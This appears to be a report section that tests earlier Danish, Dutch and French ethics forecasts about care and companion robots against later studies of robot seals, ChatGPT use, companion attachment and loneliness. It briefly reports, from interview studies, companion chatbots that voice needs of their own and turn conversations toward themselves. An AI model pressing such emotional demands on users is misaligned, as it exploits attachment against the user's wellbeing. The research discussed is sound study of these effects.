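The Dutch researchers did best on care. Royakkers and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch care would need 470,000 extra workers by 2025, and another that nearly one worker in five would have to work in care by 2040. Rathenau Instituut's *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), a two-page summary of the book for politicians, rejected the conclusion of many developers and politicians that robots would fill the gap, arguing that innovation in care was too slow. It expected robots and remote care to shift and redistribute work more than replace staff.

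The book gives several reasons. A new aid must pass long tests and prove that it is cost-effective before insurers pay for it, and investors earn nothing in the meantime. The people who use an aid seldom pay for it, so manufacturers have little reason to listen to them. The machines also needed help from carers. RIBA II, a Japanese lifting robot shaped like a teddy bear, could pick up a person weighing 80 kilos, but only after a carer had placed the patient's legs at the right angle and raised their back. In a Dutch project called KOALA, patients could reach nurses through their television at any hour. The participating organisations were pleased with it, but it did not convincingly save money or staff because it was added to existing care.

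Japan is a good place to test the forecast, since its government has spent heavily on care robots. In 2024, its health ministry still estimated that the country would need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than in 2022. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, 2021) found that nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than comparable homes without them, mainly on flexible contracts. For the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home, where he watched staff try out a lifting machine, Paro and the humanoid robot Pepper. The machines tended to create work, because staff had to fetch, clean, start and supervise them.

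Better-run homes may both buy robots and attract staff, so Eggleston and colleagues' result does not prove that robots create jobs. Wright observed only one home. But neither found the labour savings the industry had promised, and by the ministry's estimate the shortage persists. The most common "care robot" in Japanese care homes is a sensor that tells staff when a resident gets out of bed, which fits Royakkers and colleagues' expectation that smart home technology and remote monitoring would come first.

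Paro spread further than most care robots. Royakkers and colleagues report that the Danish government ordered 1,000 of the robot seals at the end of 2008, that they arrived in 2011, and that nearly all Danish institutions for older people then had one. The Netherlands had a few dozen. If the Danish figure is right, Denmark is an exception to the forecast that care robots would not spread, although one seal per institution is modest uptake and is little evidence of how often residents use it.

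In 2012 the evidence on Paro's effects was poor, consisting of a few studies, mostly exploratory Japanese ones with a small number of robots. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reported a much better test. For ten weeks, 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, were randomly assigned to provide fifteen minutes with a working Paro three times a week, the same sessions with a Paro whose electronics were off, or usual care. In video recordings, residents with the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. Compared with the switched-off seal, the working robot was better only at holding residents' attention. A standard questionnaire on agitation found no difference between the three groups.

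The Australian trial partly confirms Det Etiske Råd's view that Paro lifts the mood of some people with dementia while they are using it. It also weakens the Council's reassurance that, since staff are needed to keep residents interested in Paro, it might not reduce staffing. Residents in the trial had the robot seal to themselves, with nobody leading the session, and it still engaged them more than the soft toy did. A manager could cite that result to justify leaving people alone with the robot.

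### What people used instead

Meanwhile, ChatGPT reached far more people. In July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, who sent some 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists. Most messages were requests for practical advice, information or help with writing. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role play.

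These shares are small, but 1.9% of 18 billion is about 340 million messages a week. They also understate companionship. The share of people who confide in ChatGPT may be larger than the share of messages, since the same person may also use it for things like recipes. The study also covers only ChatGPT, while many people who want a companion use a dedicated product such as Character.AI, which reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that year, about one American adult in six had used AI for companionship. The survey question was broad, and some of those people may have tried it only once. But even if only one in ten of them used it seriously, they would outnumber the owners of all the companion robots mentioned so far.

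The Danish and Dutch writers also had different users in mind, mostly people with dementia, frail people living alone, and children with toys. Chatbot users can mostly read, type and manage an account, and they are often young. Users under 26 sent nearly half of the adult messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample. Chatbot users start the conversation themselves, usually in private, and mostly with a product that was not marketed to them as a companion.

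### Why the advisers expected a body

The advisers inferred demand from population statistics. Det Etiske Råd noted that fewer people would have to care for more old people, and that the Danish state had set aside three billion kroner for labour-saving technology up to 2015. Lau and colleagues began with Japan, where the population was projected to fall from 127 million to 89 million by 2055 and some 400,000 people with dementia were waiting for a nursing home place. These figures were sound, but they measure the need for lifting, washing and supervision, not how many people want someone to talk to, which people of all ages do. A forecaster who starts from a shortage of carers is likely to imagine a machine that does a carer's job.

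The forecast relied on robot builders for evidence of what products would be available. The visits that Lau and colleagues listed in Japan were almost all to robotics laboratories, manufacturers, ministries and exhibitions. Royakkers and colleagues relied on roadmaps in which the industry argued for public money. They recognised the problem, writing that the ambition of building a humanlike robot helped to attract research funds and that forecasts for 2050 were guesswork that nevertheless influenced budgets. Their scepticism helped them to discount the promised dates, but it helped less with the question of whether the companion would be a robot at all, since both enthusiasts and sceptics were discussing robots.

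The third reason was a theory about bonds in which Royakkers and colleagues saw the body as the social robot's great advantage, because it adds gestures, facial expressions, warmth and texture to language. They considered progress in natural language slow, since machines lacked the common sense that lets people understand what others leave unsaid. They thought it would take decades to build a robot that could hold a high-level dialogue, maintain relationships and show its own personality. A program without a body managed the dialogue in about ten years. Machines that combine this with natural gaze and gesture are still rare, so the forecast went wrong mainly because they expected all these abilities to arrive together.

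The book contains some evidence against the theory. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a tiny screen that its owner had to look after, sold more than 40 million within a few years of its 1996 launch, about as many as the furry, touchable Furby. Royakkers and colleagues mention it as Furby's predecessor and treat a physical body as the next step. They also describe ELIZA, a text program from 1966 whose users often didn't notice they were talking to a computer.

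Two of the experts they interviewed came closer still. Pieter Jonker, a roboticist at Delft, imagined a "sidekick" with little physical strength that would accompany people and give them clever ideas, probably with the help of the internet. Jonker said it might not even travel with them physically and could be built into virtual reality glasses or a walking frame. Jonker also thought engineers might teach robots to respond sensibly to emotions before they could build them safe and efficient bodies. Hans Rietman, a professor of rehabilitation medicine, expected that talking with a social robot might one day be hard to distinguish from talking with a person. Rietman recalled a Canadian experiment in which a patient began within five minutes to treat a small, obviously mechanical robot with a human voice as a living being. Royakkers and colleagues printed both interviews but did not revise their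 picture of the companion in the final chapter.

The theory had some basis, because a body may well matter for people with advanced dementia, who cannot use a chat window but can stroke a robotic seal. In the Australian trial, even a switched-off Paro had some effect as a soft object. The mistake was to assume that because this group needs a body, bonds in general require one. Det Etiske Råd avoided this mistake in its definition of relationship technology but made it when describing products.

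### Which warnings need a machine in the room

Some of the Danish warnings also apply to chatbots. A chatbot can simulate feelings, encourage a one-sided relationship and collect intimate facts about its user as easily as a robot can, and often more easily, because people tell it things in words. The question of who is responsible for behaviour a machine has learned from its users also remains, although a chatbot cannot crush someone's arm as a robot could.

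Other warnings apply only to physical machines. The Council's proposal to limit a home robot's strength makes no sense for a program on a phone. The Council also worried that care could become "sterile" if machines wash and lift people and nobody touches them any more. That could still happen in homes with washing or lifting machines, but a chatbot neither causes nor prevents it.

The warning that managers will use technology to replace human care when money is short depends more on the technology being used in an institution than on its having a body. It applies only where an employer decides how much human contact a resident gets. Most people who talk to a companion chatbot decide that for themselves, so their use of it cannot confirm the warning, even if they see less of other people as a result.

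Det Etiske Råd's safeguards apply less well to downloaded companions than its warnings do. The Council wanted a forum that included the people in need of care to decide whether a robot should come into a home, carers to monitor whether it harmed a resident's dignity, and research ethics committees to approve trials. Each safeguard relies on a responsible person overseeing the machine's use. Someone who downloads a companion on their own has no such person, and the developer can change the product for millions of users at once without asking any committee.

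### Verdicts

The table separates what the advisers forecast themselves from what they passed on.

| Claim | Whose claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A butler robot for the home is not far off | Det Etiske Råd | Not borne out |
| Robots as relationship technology will become everyday technology | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: relationship technology did, mostly without robots |
| People will deal with social machines naturally, without a keyboard | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: everyday language, but often typed |
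| Every South Korean household will own a robot by 2020 | Korean ministry, in Royakkers and colleagues | Not borne out, even counting vacuum cleaners |
| Japan will have a 6,000 billion yen robot market in 2025 | Japanese ministry, in Royakkers and colleagues | Not borne out |
| Robots will make up almost half of Japan's workforce in 2025 | Japanese government, in Lau and colleagues | Not borne out |
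| The robot market will turn to consumers from 2020 | European industry platform, in Royakkers and colleagues | Partly borne out with vacuum cleaners, which were already selling in millions; not borne out for companions |
| A robot in every home by 2015 is very unlikely | Royakkers and colleagues | Borne out |
| Households will not use simple cleaning robots in large numbers | Royakkers and colleagues | Not borne out |
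| Social robots will remain gadgets for about ten years | Royakkers and colleagues | Borne out |
| High-level dialogue with a social machine is decades away | Royakkers and colleagues | Not borne out |
| Care robots will not spread on a large scale within ten years | Royakkers and colleagues | Borne out, with Paro in Denmark as a possible exception |
| Robots will not solve staff shortages in care | Rathenau Instituut | Borne out |

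## Pretended feelings and emotional attachment

Of the Danish Council's warnings about robot seals, those about pretence apply most easily to chatbots. Pretence here means a machine's display of feelings or an inner life that its makers do not claim it has. The Council reached these warnings through a series of factual claims and moral judgments.

### The Danish argument

Makers of relationship technology have a reason to encourage users to form an emotional relationship with it, because that relationship is the user interface. Det Etiske Råd wrote that social robotics deliberately strengthens the ordinary human tendency to treat objects as alive. Social robots invite the user to play along and interpret a contented squeak or a steady gaze as a sign of feeling.

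It takes very little to start such a relation. Children bring dolls to life in play, and robot researchers had been building on the same habit for decades. Kismet was designed on the principle that a few striking features in its looks and reactions decide whether people warm to it. The Council saw from Kismet and Paro that a bond does not require advanced intelligence.

People can also form a bond with a machine without being mistaken about what it is. The Council cited research on Aibo's owners, who knew it was a machine but still responded to it as if it had a mind. However, they did not think they had any moral duty to care for it, which led to the Council's worry about self-centred relations.

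The Council then asked whether pretence is wrong in itself, even when nobody tries to make the user believe it. Members recognised that many people are immediately uncomfortable with the idea, because a simulated relationship seems like a cheat compared with a real one. It may also seem beneath a person's dignity, especially when others arrange it for a child or someone with dementia.

The Council's answer was a scale from a kind of deception to pure play, in which the user is fully aware that the robot is a mechanical toy or aid. A user's place on the scale depends on age and circumstances, so a robot misleads young children and people with severe dementia more than it misleads others. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, Wei Qi Koh, who studies robot pets in dementia care, gives an example from the deception end, in which some people thought the animal had died when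 a robot pet's battery ran out.

The Council accepted pretence, even towards people who cannot judge for themselves, if contact with the machine improves their wellbeing. Carers also have to keep checking that it does not violate the person's dignity, which includes watching how other people treat them. Other residents might, for instance, look down on someone who is absorbed in a machine and treat them like a child.

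The Council treated its worry about selfishness separately, because pretended relationships with machines might dull people's feelings for each other even if every user knew exactly what the machine was.

### Whether comfort from a machine depends on a delusion

Other writers judged pretence more severely. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that robots cannot care about anyone, so people who feel cared for by a robot are deluded, consciously or not, about what it offers. They think this delusion is bad because people have a weak duty to see the world as it is and, more importantly, because most people want to be loved and cared for, not just to believe that they are. They compare the robot companion to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life, which they say most of us would refuse to enter. They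 accept that, other things being equal, it is better for old people to be happy than sad, but they still call the wish to put robots in caring roles morally reprehensible.

The Danish Council held that a benefit to the user could justify pretence. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that benefits that depend on an illusion are mostly not real. If they are right, making a resident calmer does not settle whether the pretence is justified, because the calm comes from a mistaken belief.

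Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, object that this is an oversimplification, because people can enjoy acting as if a machine understood them while remaining aware that it doesn't. They cite a study of children who met Kismet and a second robot, Cog. Even after researchers showed them how the robots worked, the children went on seeing them as possible friends. In another study, pre-school children gave similar answers about Aibo and a stuffed dog but tried more often to get a response from Aibo.

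Some of the benefits may also be unrelated to belief. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he was given an Aibo, because it gave the family something to talk about. However, the Sharkeys pointed out that studies of robot pets often compared them with no activity at all, so a visitor who held the person's hand and chatted might have done more good. They also reported that residents of one Japanese care home lost interest in a talking robot after about a month.

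The dispute is about whether feeling cared for by a machine requires a false belief about it. Sparrow and Sparrow's claim is hard to refute because they include unconscious beliefs, and any warm reaction can count as a sign of one. The testable version of their claim is that people who understand what the machine is will not become attached to it, or will become much less attached.

The British *Principles of Robotics* come closer to Sparrow and Sparrow's concern but set a weaker rule. A group of researchers, lawyers and artists drafted them in September 2010 at a meeting organised by the engineering research council EPSRC and its arts counterpart, and published them online in 2011 (reprinted in Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Under the fourth principle, designers should not use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.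 The group thought that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, and that this can even be desirable, but that anyone who deals with it should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and see what it really is. They found this principle the hardest to phrase and were unsure how to apply it. They considered visible bar codes, or a register in which a parent could look up a robot's functions.

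Their commentary also contains a warning that the Danish booklet lacks. Once a user is attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires, and meeting these could unfairly cost the owner or the family more money. This danger comes from the company's interest in selling and does not depend on the user's age or state of mind.

CERNA approached the subject through attachment, which Grinbaum and colleagues define as an emotional tie that comes from giving attention to a person or object and creates intimacy with it. The definition does not mention belief or pretence, which fits their observation that people project feelings onto mine-clearing robots and robot vacuum cleaners, even though these machines display none. CERNA told researchers to study whether a robot needs to provoke emotion at all, and to investigate the effects of imitating a human voice, including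 effects outside the robot's intended use. It also said that a team whose project might cause attachment should work out with potential users how to evaluate it. Asking whether the emotion is necessary is useful because, if it adds nothing to the machine's purpose, nobody has to decide how much pretence is acceptable.

### How attached chatbot users become

Psychologists who study attachment look for four signs of it: wanting to stay close to someone, being distressed by separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the rest of life. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), all four appear among users of AI companions. The psychologist Julian De Freitas makes the same argument, and Harvard's D3 Institute describes two of the studies he bases it on. In one, 14 users of Replika, a companion app, made it part of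 routines such as lunch or going to bed. In the other, Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Emotional attachment was the most frequent emotional outcome, appearing in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of the total. Some users described intense grief when a character was deleted or became inaccessible. People who post about a chatbot probably care about it more than those who don't, so attachment is probably less common among users as a whole. The analysis is also relevant to the Danish dignity test. In 552 posts, users felt ashamed, or feared they would, if others found their conversations. The Council expected carers to watch for this kind of humiliation, but chatbot users try to avoid it themselves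 by keeping their chats secret.

Surveys and posts cannot show whether the machine causes the attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in randomised trials. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open language model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived through things and showed a personal interest in the user. Much of what the researchers varied was therefore pretence in the Danish sense, although they didn't separate it from the other friendly behaviour.

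In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A further 1,506 had a single conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about emotional matters or politics. On a 100-point scale, people who talked to a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to a cold one, and about 10 points better understood. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off somewhat.

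The trial supports the Danish Council's account of how the technology works, since displays of feeling did strengthen the bond. Its results also fit CERNA's definition, because sadness at the end of conversations grew over the four weeks in every group, including among people whose model avoided any show of friendship. Regular attention to a machine seems to be enough to create some attachment. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

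The results also partly answer CERNA's question about whether emotion is necessary. People found the warm models more engaging and likeable than the cold ones but no more helpful, and the lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health. For a general assistant, then, friendliness was mostly unnecessary, and attachment remained as its appeal faded. These findings apply less to products that people choose for company, because people want warmth from them.

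The AI industry was slow to ask such questions. OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. They were surprised that using voice instead of text made no difference. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, and unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

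A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The company was looking for exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, not just fondness. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

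The 0.15% estimate could be too high, because OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of such rare cases. A detector that wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would produce two thirds of that figure. The estimate could also be too low, because OpenAI can count only attachments that people reveal in their messages, and ChatGPT is not mainly a companion product. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily, but most of this use probably does not involve the kind of attachment that OpenAI was counting.

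### When the company changes the companion

Attachment was most visible when companies altered products people had grown used to. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role play, which had been a selling point of its paid version. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and some described the change as a bereavement. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

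OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more petitions and protests. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was hundreds of thousands of people.

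Some of the protesters had not formed a bond with the model but preferred its prose or had built their work around it. OpenAI also saw the change as partly an improvement in safety. Its *Helping people when they need it most* lists less unhealthy emotional reliance among the advantages of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. The features that made some users miss the old model may therefore have been the ones OpenAI wanted to reduce.

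Smaller changes can upset people too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of how people become dependent on AI companions, connects distress to replies that differ from what the user has come to expect. One participant wrote to her companion that she didn't know what had changed between them.

Neither the Danish Council nor CERNA considered what happens when a maker changes or withdraws a machine that people love. Robot seals in care homes break down one at a time, and their owners can have them repaired, but a company can change the character of every copy of a chatbot overnight. The Tamagotchi was an early warning of sorts. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some of the virtual pets had a happier ending, growing up and leaving with a partner. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that companion chatbots could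 have similar endings, because relationships with them currently have no natural end.

### The machine that needs its user

Chatbots have changed one part of the Aibo finding, but people still respond to a machine as a person while knowing what it is. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed yet attribute intentions to it. Knox and colleagues reprint a post from about 2022 by a Replika user who begins, "I know this is an AI, a program", and then worries about what will become of the companion when they can no longer talk to it.

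Aibo's owners felt no such duty, but some Replika users do. They have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting their account. The chatbots encourage this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with users whose companions often expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs in the relationship.

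The Danish worry about selfishness assumed that the machine arouses feelings but makes no demands, and these cases weaken that premise. They also support much of what Boden and colleagues warned about, because the machine claims to have needs and the attached user feels obliged to meet them. The evidence on money is weaker. OpenAI's paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o when others lost it, so attachment gave some people a reason to pay, but the model had not asked them to. The interviews show that companions hold on to users' attention, but not that their makers designed the pleas for this purpose. A language model may simply have learned such lines from fiction and from people's messages to each other.

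### Whether it helps to tell people

If the harm comes from deception, telling users that they are talking to a machine should remove most of it. Lawmakers have begun to require such notices, so it matters whether they work.

The best direct test is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 492 German university students did a 15-minute online exercise in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by other students and some by a language model playing invented students. In one part of the study, 334 participants discussed emotional topics, and the researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, regardless of who had written the answers. The same answers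 appeared under both labels, so only the label could explain any difference between the two groups.

Participants who believed their partner was an AI rated their closeness afterwards at 3.72 on average, against 4.17 for those who believed it was a person. They also wrote answers about 8% shorter. Their closeness still rose by about 1.0 points during the conversation, roughly five sixths of the 1.2-point rise among those given the human label. Part of the final gap must therefore have existed before the first question, perhaps because people expected less of an AI.

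Participants in this study were meeting their partner for the first time, and the partner's replies had nothing to do with what they wrote. The study therefore cannot show how a reminder affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. The label may matter less to such users, because they already know the companion is an AI.

PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* covers a small experiment in which a human introduction made people reveal more about themselves to a chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't human. The Sharkeys described a similar effect, in which people can play along with a presentation they do not believe and still be affected by it.

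Reminders might even do harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. Many people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and won't judge them, so the reminder tells them nothing new. It may also worsen the distress of someone who is already isolated. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI because it felt like having no one else, and a reminder would have repeated the fact that hurt them.

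Laestadius and Campos-Castillo propose a hypothesis but did not test it in a trial. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. The case for disclosure remains strong where people might mistake an AI for a human, as students did in the Freiburg experiment when researchers told them that a chatbot was human. On emotional topics, those students felt closer to the AI than other participants did to real people.

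OpenAI has tried an alternative to notices by training ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when users show signs of emotional reliance. In its published example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, and the model replies that it wants to add to what people give, not replace them. This is almost the same as the Danish Council's rule for Paro. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update cut replies that fall short of its own standard for such conversations by about 80%. The estimate covers only the model's replies, and there is no equivalent figure for whether users became less dependent.

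### Attached adults who know what they are talking to

The Danish account fits a person with dementia who believes that a robot seal is alive. It applies much less well to a competent adult who knows that a chatbot is a program, talks to it every night and grieves when the company changes it. On the Council's scale this person is at the play end, where deception is no longer the problem. The Council's remaining worry is about how the user treats other people, which doesn't cover harm to the user.

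The scale also implies that people's positions are fairly stable, since the Council linked them to age and circumstances. But contact with the machine can change what people believe about it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to see the warm models relatively more as friends than as tools, and their general beliefs about AI consciousness shifted over the four weeks. Technical knowledge is not complete protection either. *Social Robots and Society* recounts how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly declared in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person who deserved rights. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was software, so labelling it as software would not have addressed the disagreement.

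The Council's condition that pretence must benefit the user remains more useful than its scale, because it can be applied wherever a user falls on that scale. The warm models in the four-week trial did not meet the condition, since they produced attachment without a measurable benefit. But the Council set it for people who cannot judge for themselves. Competent adults are entitled to pastimes that do them no good, and novelists do not have to prove that loving a character improves a reader's health. Extending the condition to all users would let officials decide which affections are worthwhile.

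The British principle has the advantage of being a rule about exploitation, which is easier to defend. Its text protects only "vulnerable users", as the Danish account does, but its commentary treats attachment itself as a source of vulnerability. Boden and colleagues also wanted people to be able to find out what a robot "was really manufactured to do". Adults who know that a companion is a program may not know whether the company rewards it for keeping conversations going, or whether its displays of sadness at a goodbye make users stay. That information is more useful to them than a reminder that the companion is not human. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) later moved in a similar direction. It concentrates on the harm that deception does, such as misplaced trust, and proposes legislation and a way of assessing sensitive uses in advance.

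### Verdicts

This report gives verdicts on the factual claims around the Council's judgment that pretence can be acceptable, but not on the judgment itself, which is a moral one. The only CERNA statement in the table is its definition of attachment, since the rest is advice.

| Claim | Whose claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People form bonds with machines that lack advanced intelligence | Det Etiske Råd | Borne out, although adults' interest seldom lasted until machines could converse |
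| People who know it is a machine still respond to it as if it had a mind | Det Etiske Råd, from research on Aibo | Borne out |
| Users do not feel that the machine has a claim on their care | Det Etiske Råd, from research on Aibo | Partly borne out: some users of companion chatbots feel responsible for them |
| How far a machine misleads its user depends on the user's age and circumstances | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: it fits dementia care, but contact with a chatbot can also change beliefs |
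| Pretence can improve the user's wellbeing | Det Etiske Råd | Partly borne out: brief effects with Paro, none measured after four weeks with chatbots |
| Attachment comes from giving attention to a person or object | Grinbaum and colleagues | Borne out: some attachment grew even to cold chatbots |
| Makers could exploit attachment by claiming that the machine has needs | Boden and colleagues | Partly borne out: companions express needs, but the link to extra costs is weak |
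| Reminding people that it is a machine is the best way to protect them | Boden and colleagues | Not borne out for users who already know; still useful against real mistakes |
| People feel cared for by machines only because they are deluded | Sparrow and Sparrow | Not borne out for conscious beliefs; cannot be judged for unconscious ones |

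## Effects on human contact and on children

An adult who grows attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is may still lose something if it takes the place of other people. Det Etiske Råd considered whether machines would supplement or replace human contact the most conspicuous ethical problem with social robots and other technology in the care of old people. The Danish and Dutch advisers also reported fears that one-sided relationships would make people harsher or clumsier with each other, and that children would suffer most.

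### What the advisers feared

The Council thought managers or families could let robots replace human care. Its warning about care homes short of money did not assume ill will, because a home that introduced a robot to supplement its carers could use it in their place when there were too few of them. The Council also thought relatives might feel less obliged to look after one another once a machine could do some of the work.

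It also hoped that if machines washed people and helped them use the toilet, staff and relatives might have more time for conversation and company, and people might come to see these as the core of human care. But members recognised that tenderness, touch and conversation often come about because someone needs practical help with washing or getting around, so a machine that meets that need may also remove an occasion for human contact.

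The Council reported another argument about selfishness besides the worry about relationships that benefit only one side. Some robot researchers and commentators wanted rules for how people treat humanlike robots, because people who get used to treating such machines as they please might lose some respect and empathy for other people.

Jan Staman, director of the Rathenau Instituut, described a related fear, which he attributed to others, in the preface to the book by Royakkers and colleagues. The fear was that people who spend too much time with socially skilled robots might lose abilities they can only practise with each other, such as coping with rejection and making up after a quarrel. Staman called this "sociale de-skilling" and asked how society could prevent it. The preface also mentions that robots could help autistic people learn to recognise emotions in small steps and in a safe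 setting.

Both bodies were concerned first about the young. The Council worried about narcissism mainly in children, and Staman cited researchers who believed that children raised with mobile phones and social media were already less empathetic, because relationships through devices involve less commitment.

### Why lonely users prove little

In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of young people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It had 15,925 respondents (Век, *Исследование*, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person.

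Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. They also found that friendships with people online mostly add to friendships in person, but said their data did not show whether AI companions supplement human relationships or replace them.

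Swedish figures show a similar pattern. *Ungas artificiella relationer*, Strandell's 2026 memo for the Swedish media authority, describes a representative survey of 1,745 people aged 15 to 24. Among them, 52% had asked AI for advice or support with everyday problems, 24% had talked to it about how they were feeling, and 15% had used it for company, which corresponds to about 187,000 young Swedes. Of those who felt lonely, 23% had used it for company, compared with 12% of those who felt they had many friends. Young people who reported depression were also more likely to have used it for company.

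Such figures cannot settle how chatbots affect loneliness, because a single survey can make a helpful chatbot look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers close to the Swedish proportions, that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 24% of the lonely and 12% of the others use a chatbot for company. Then 48 of the 144 users are lonely, or 33%, compared with 152 of the 856 non-users, or 18%. Users are more likely to be lonely even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. If the chatbot then stops a quarter of its lonely users from being lonely, 36 of the 144 users are still lonely, or 25%, which is still more than the 18% among non-users.

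Something else may also cause both the loneliness and the chatting, such as depression or a move to a new town. The survey cannot show what people would have done instead of chatting. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely, so chatting may replace scrolling and leave friendships unchanged.

### Experiments with a chatbot

People who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't, but researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to use one at random. Short experiments tend to find that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching online videos. In a week-long study, people also felt less lonely after the sessions. But people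 can feel less lonely after a chat and still see less of others, for example if the chat replaces a phone call that would have done them more good.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested this more directly. They assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more effects on their dealings with family and friends. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later.

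Earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano review also give no clear evidence that chatbots replace human contact. In one from 2021, before ChatGPT, participants talked to a chatbot seven times in three weeks, liked it less over time and did not consider it a friend. In another, 89 people used a modern chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day and came to like other people's company more.

The four-week study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, is more often quoted as evidence of harm. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults, about 40 years old on average, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.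 By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. It also cannot show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because participants decided how long they talked.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, and voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. These comparisons hold daily time constant, which can distort the results because voice itself led people to talk longer. Participants also spent only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, and about seven in ten had never used a companion chatbot. The larger British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which also ran for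 four weeks, likewise found no measurable change in social health.

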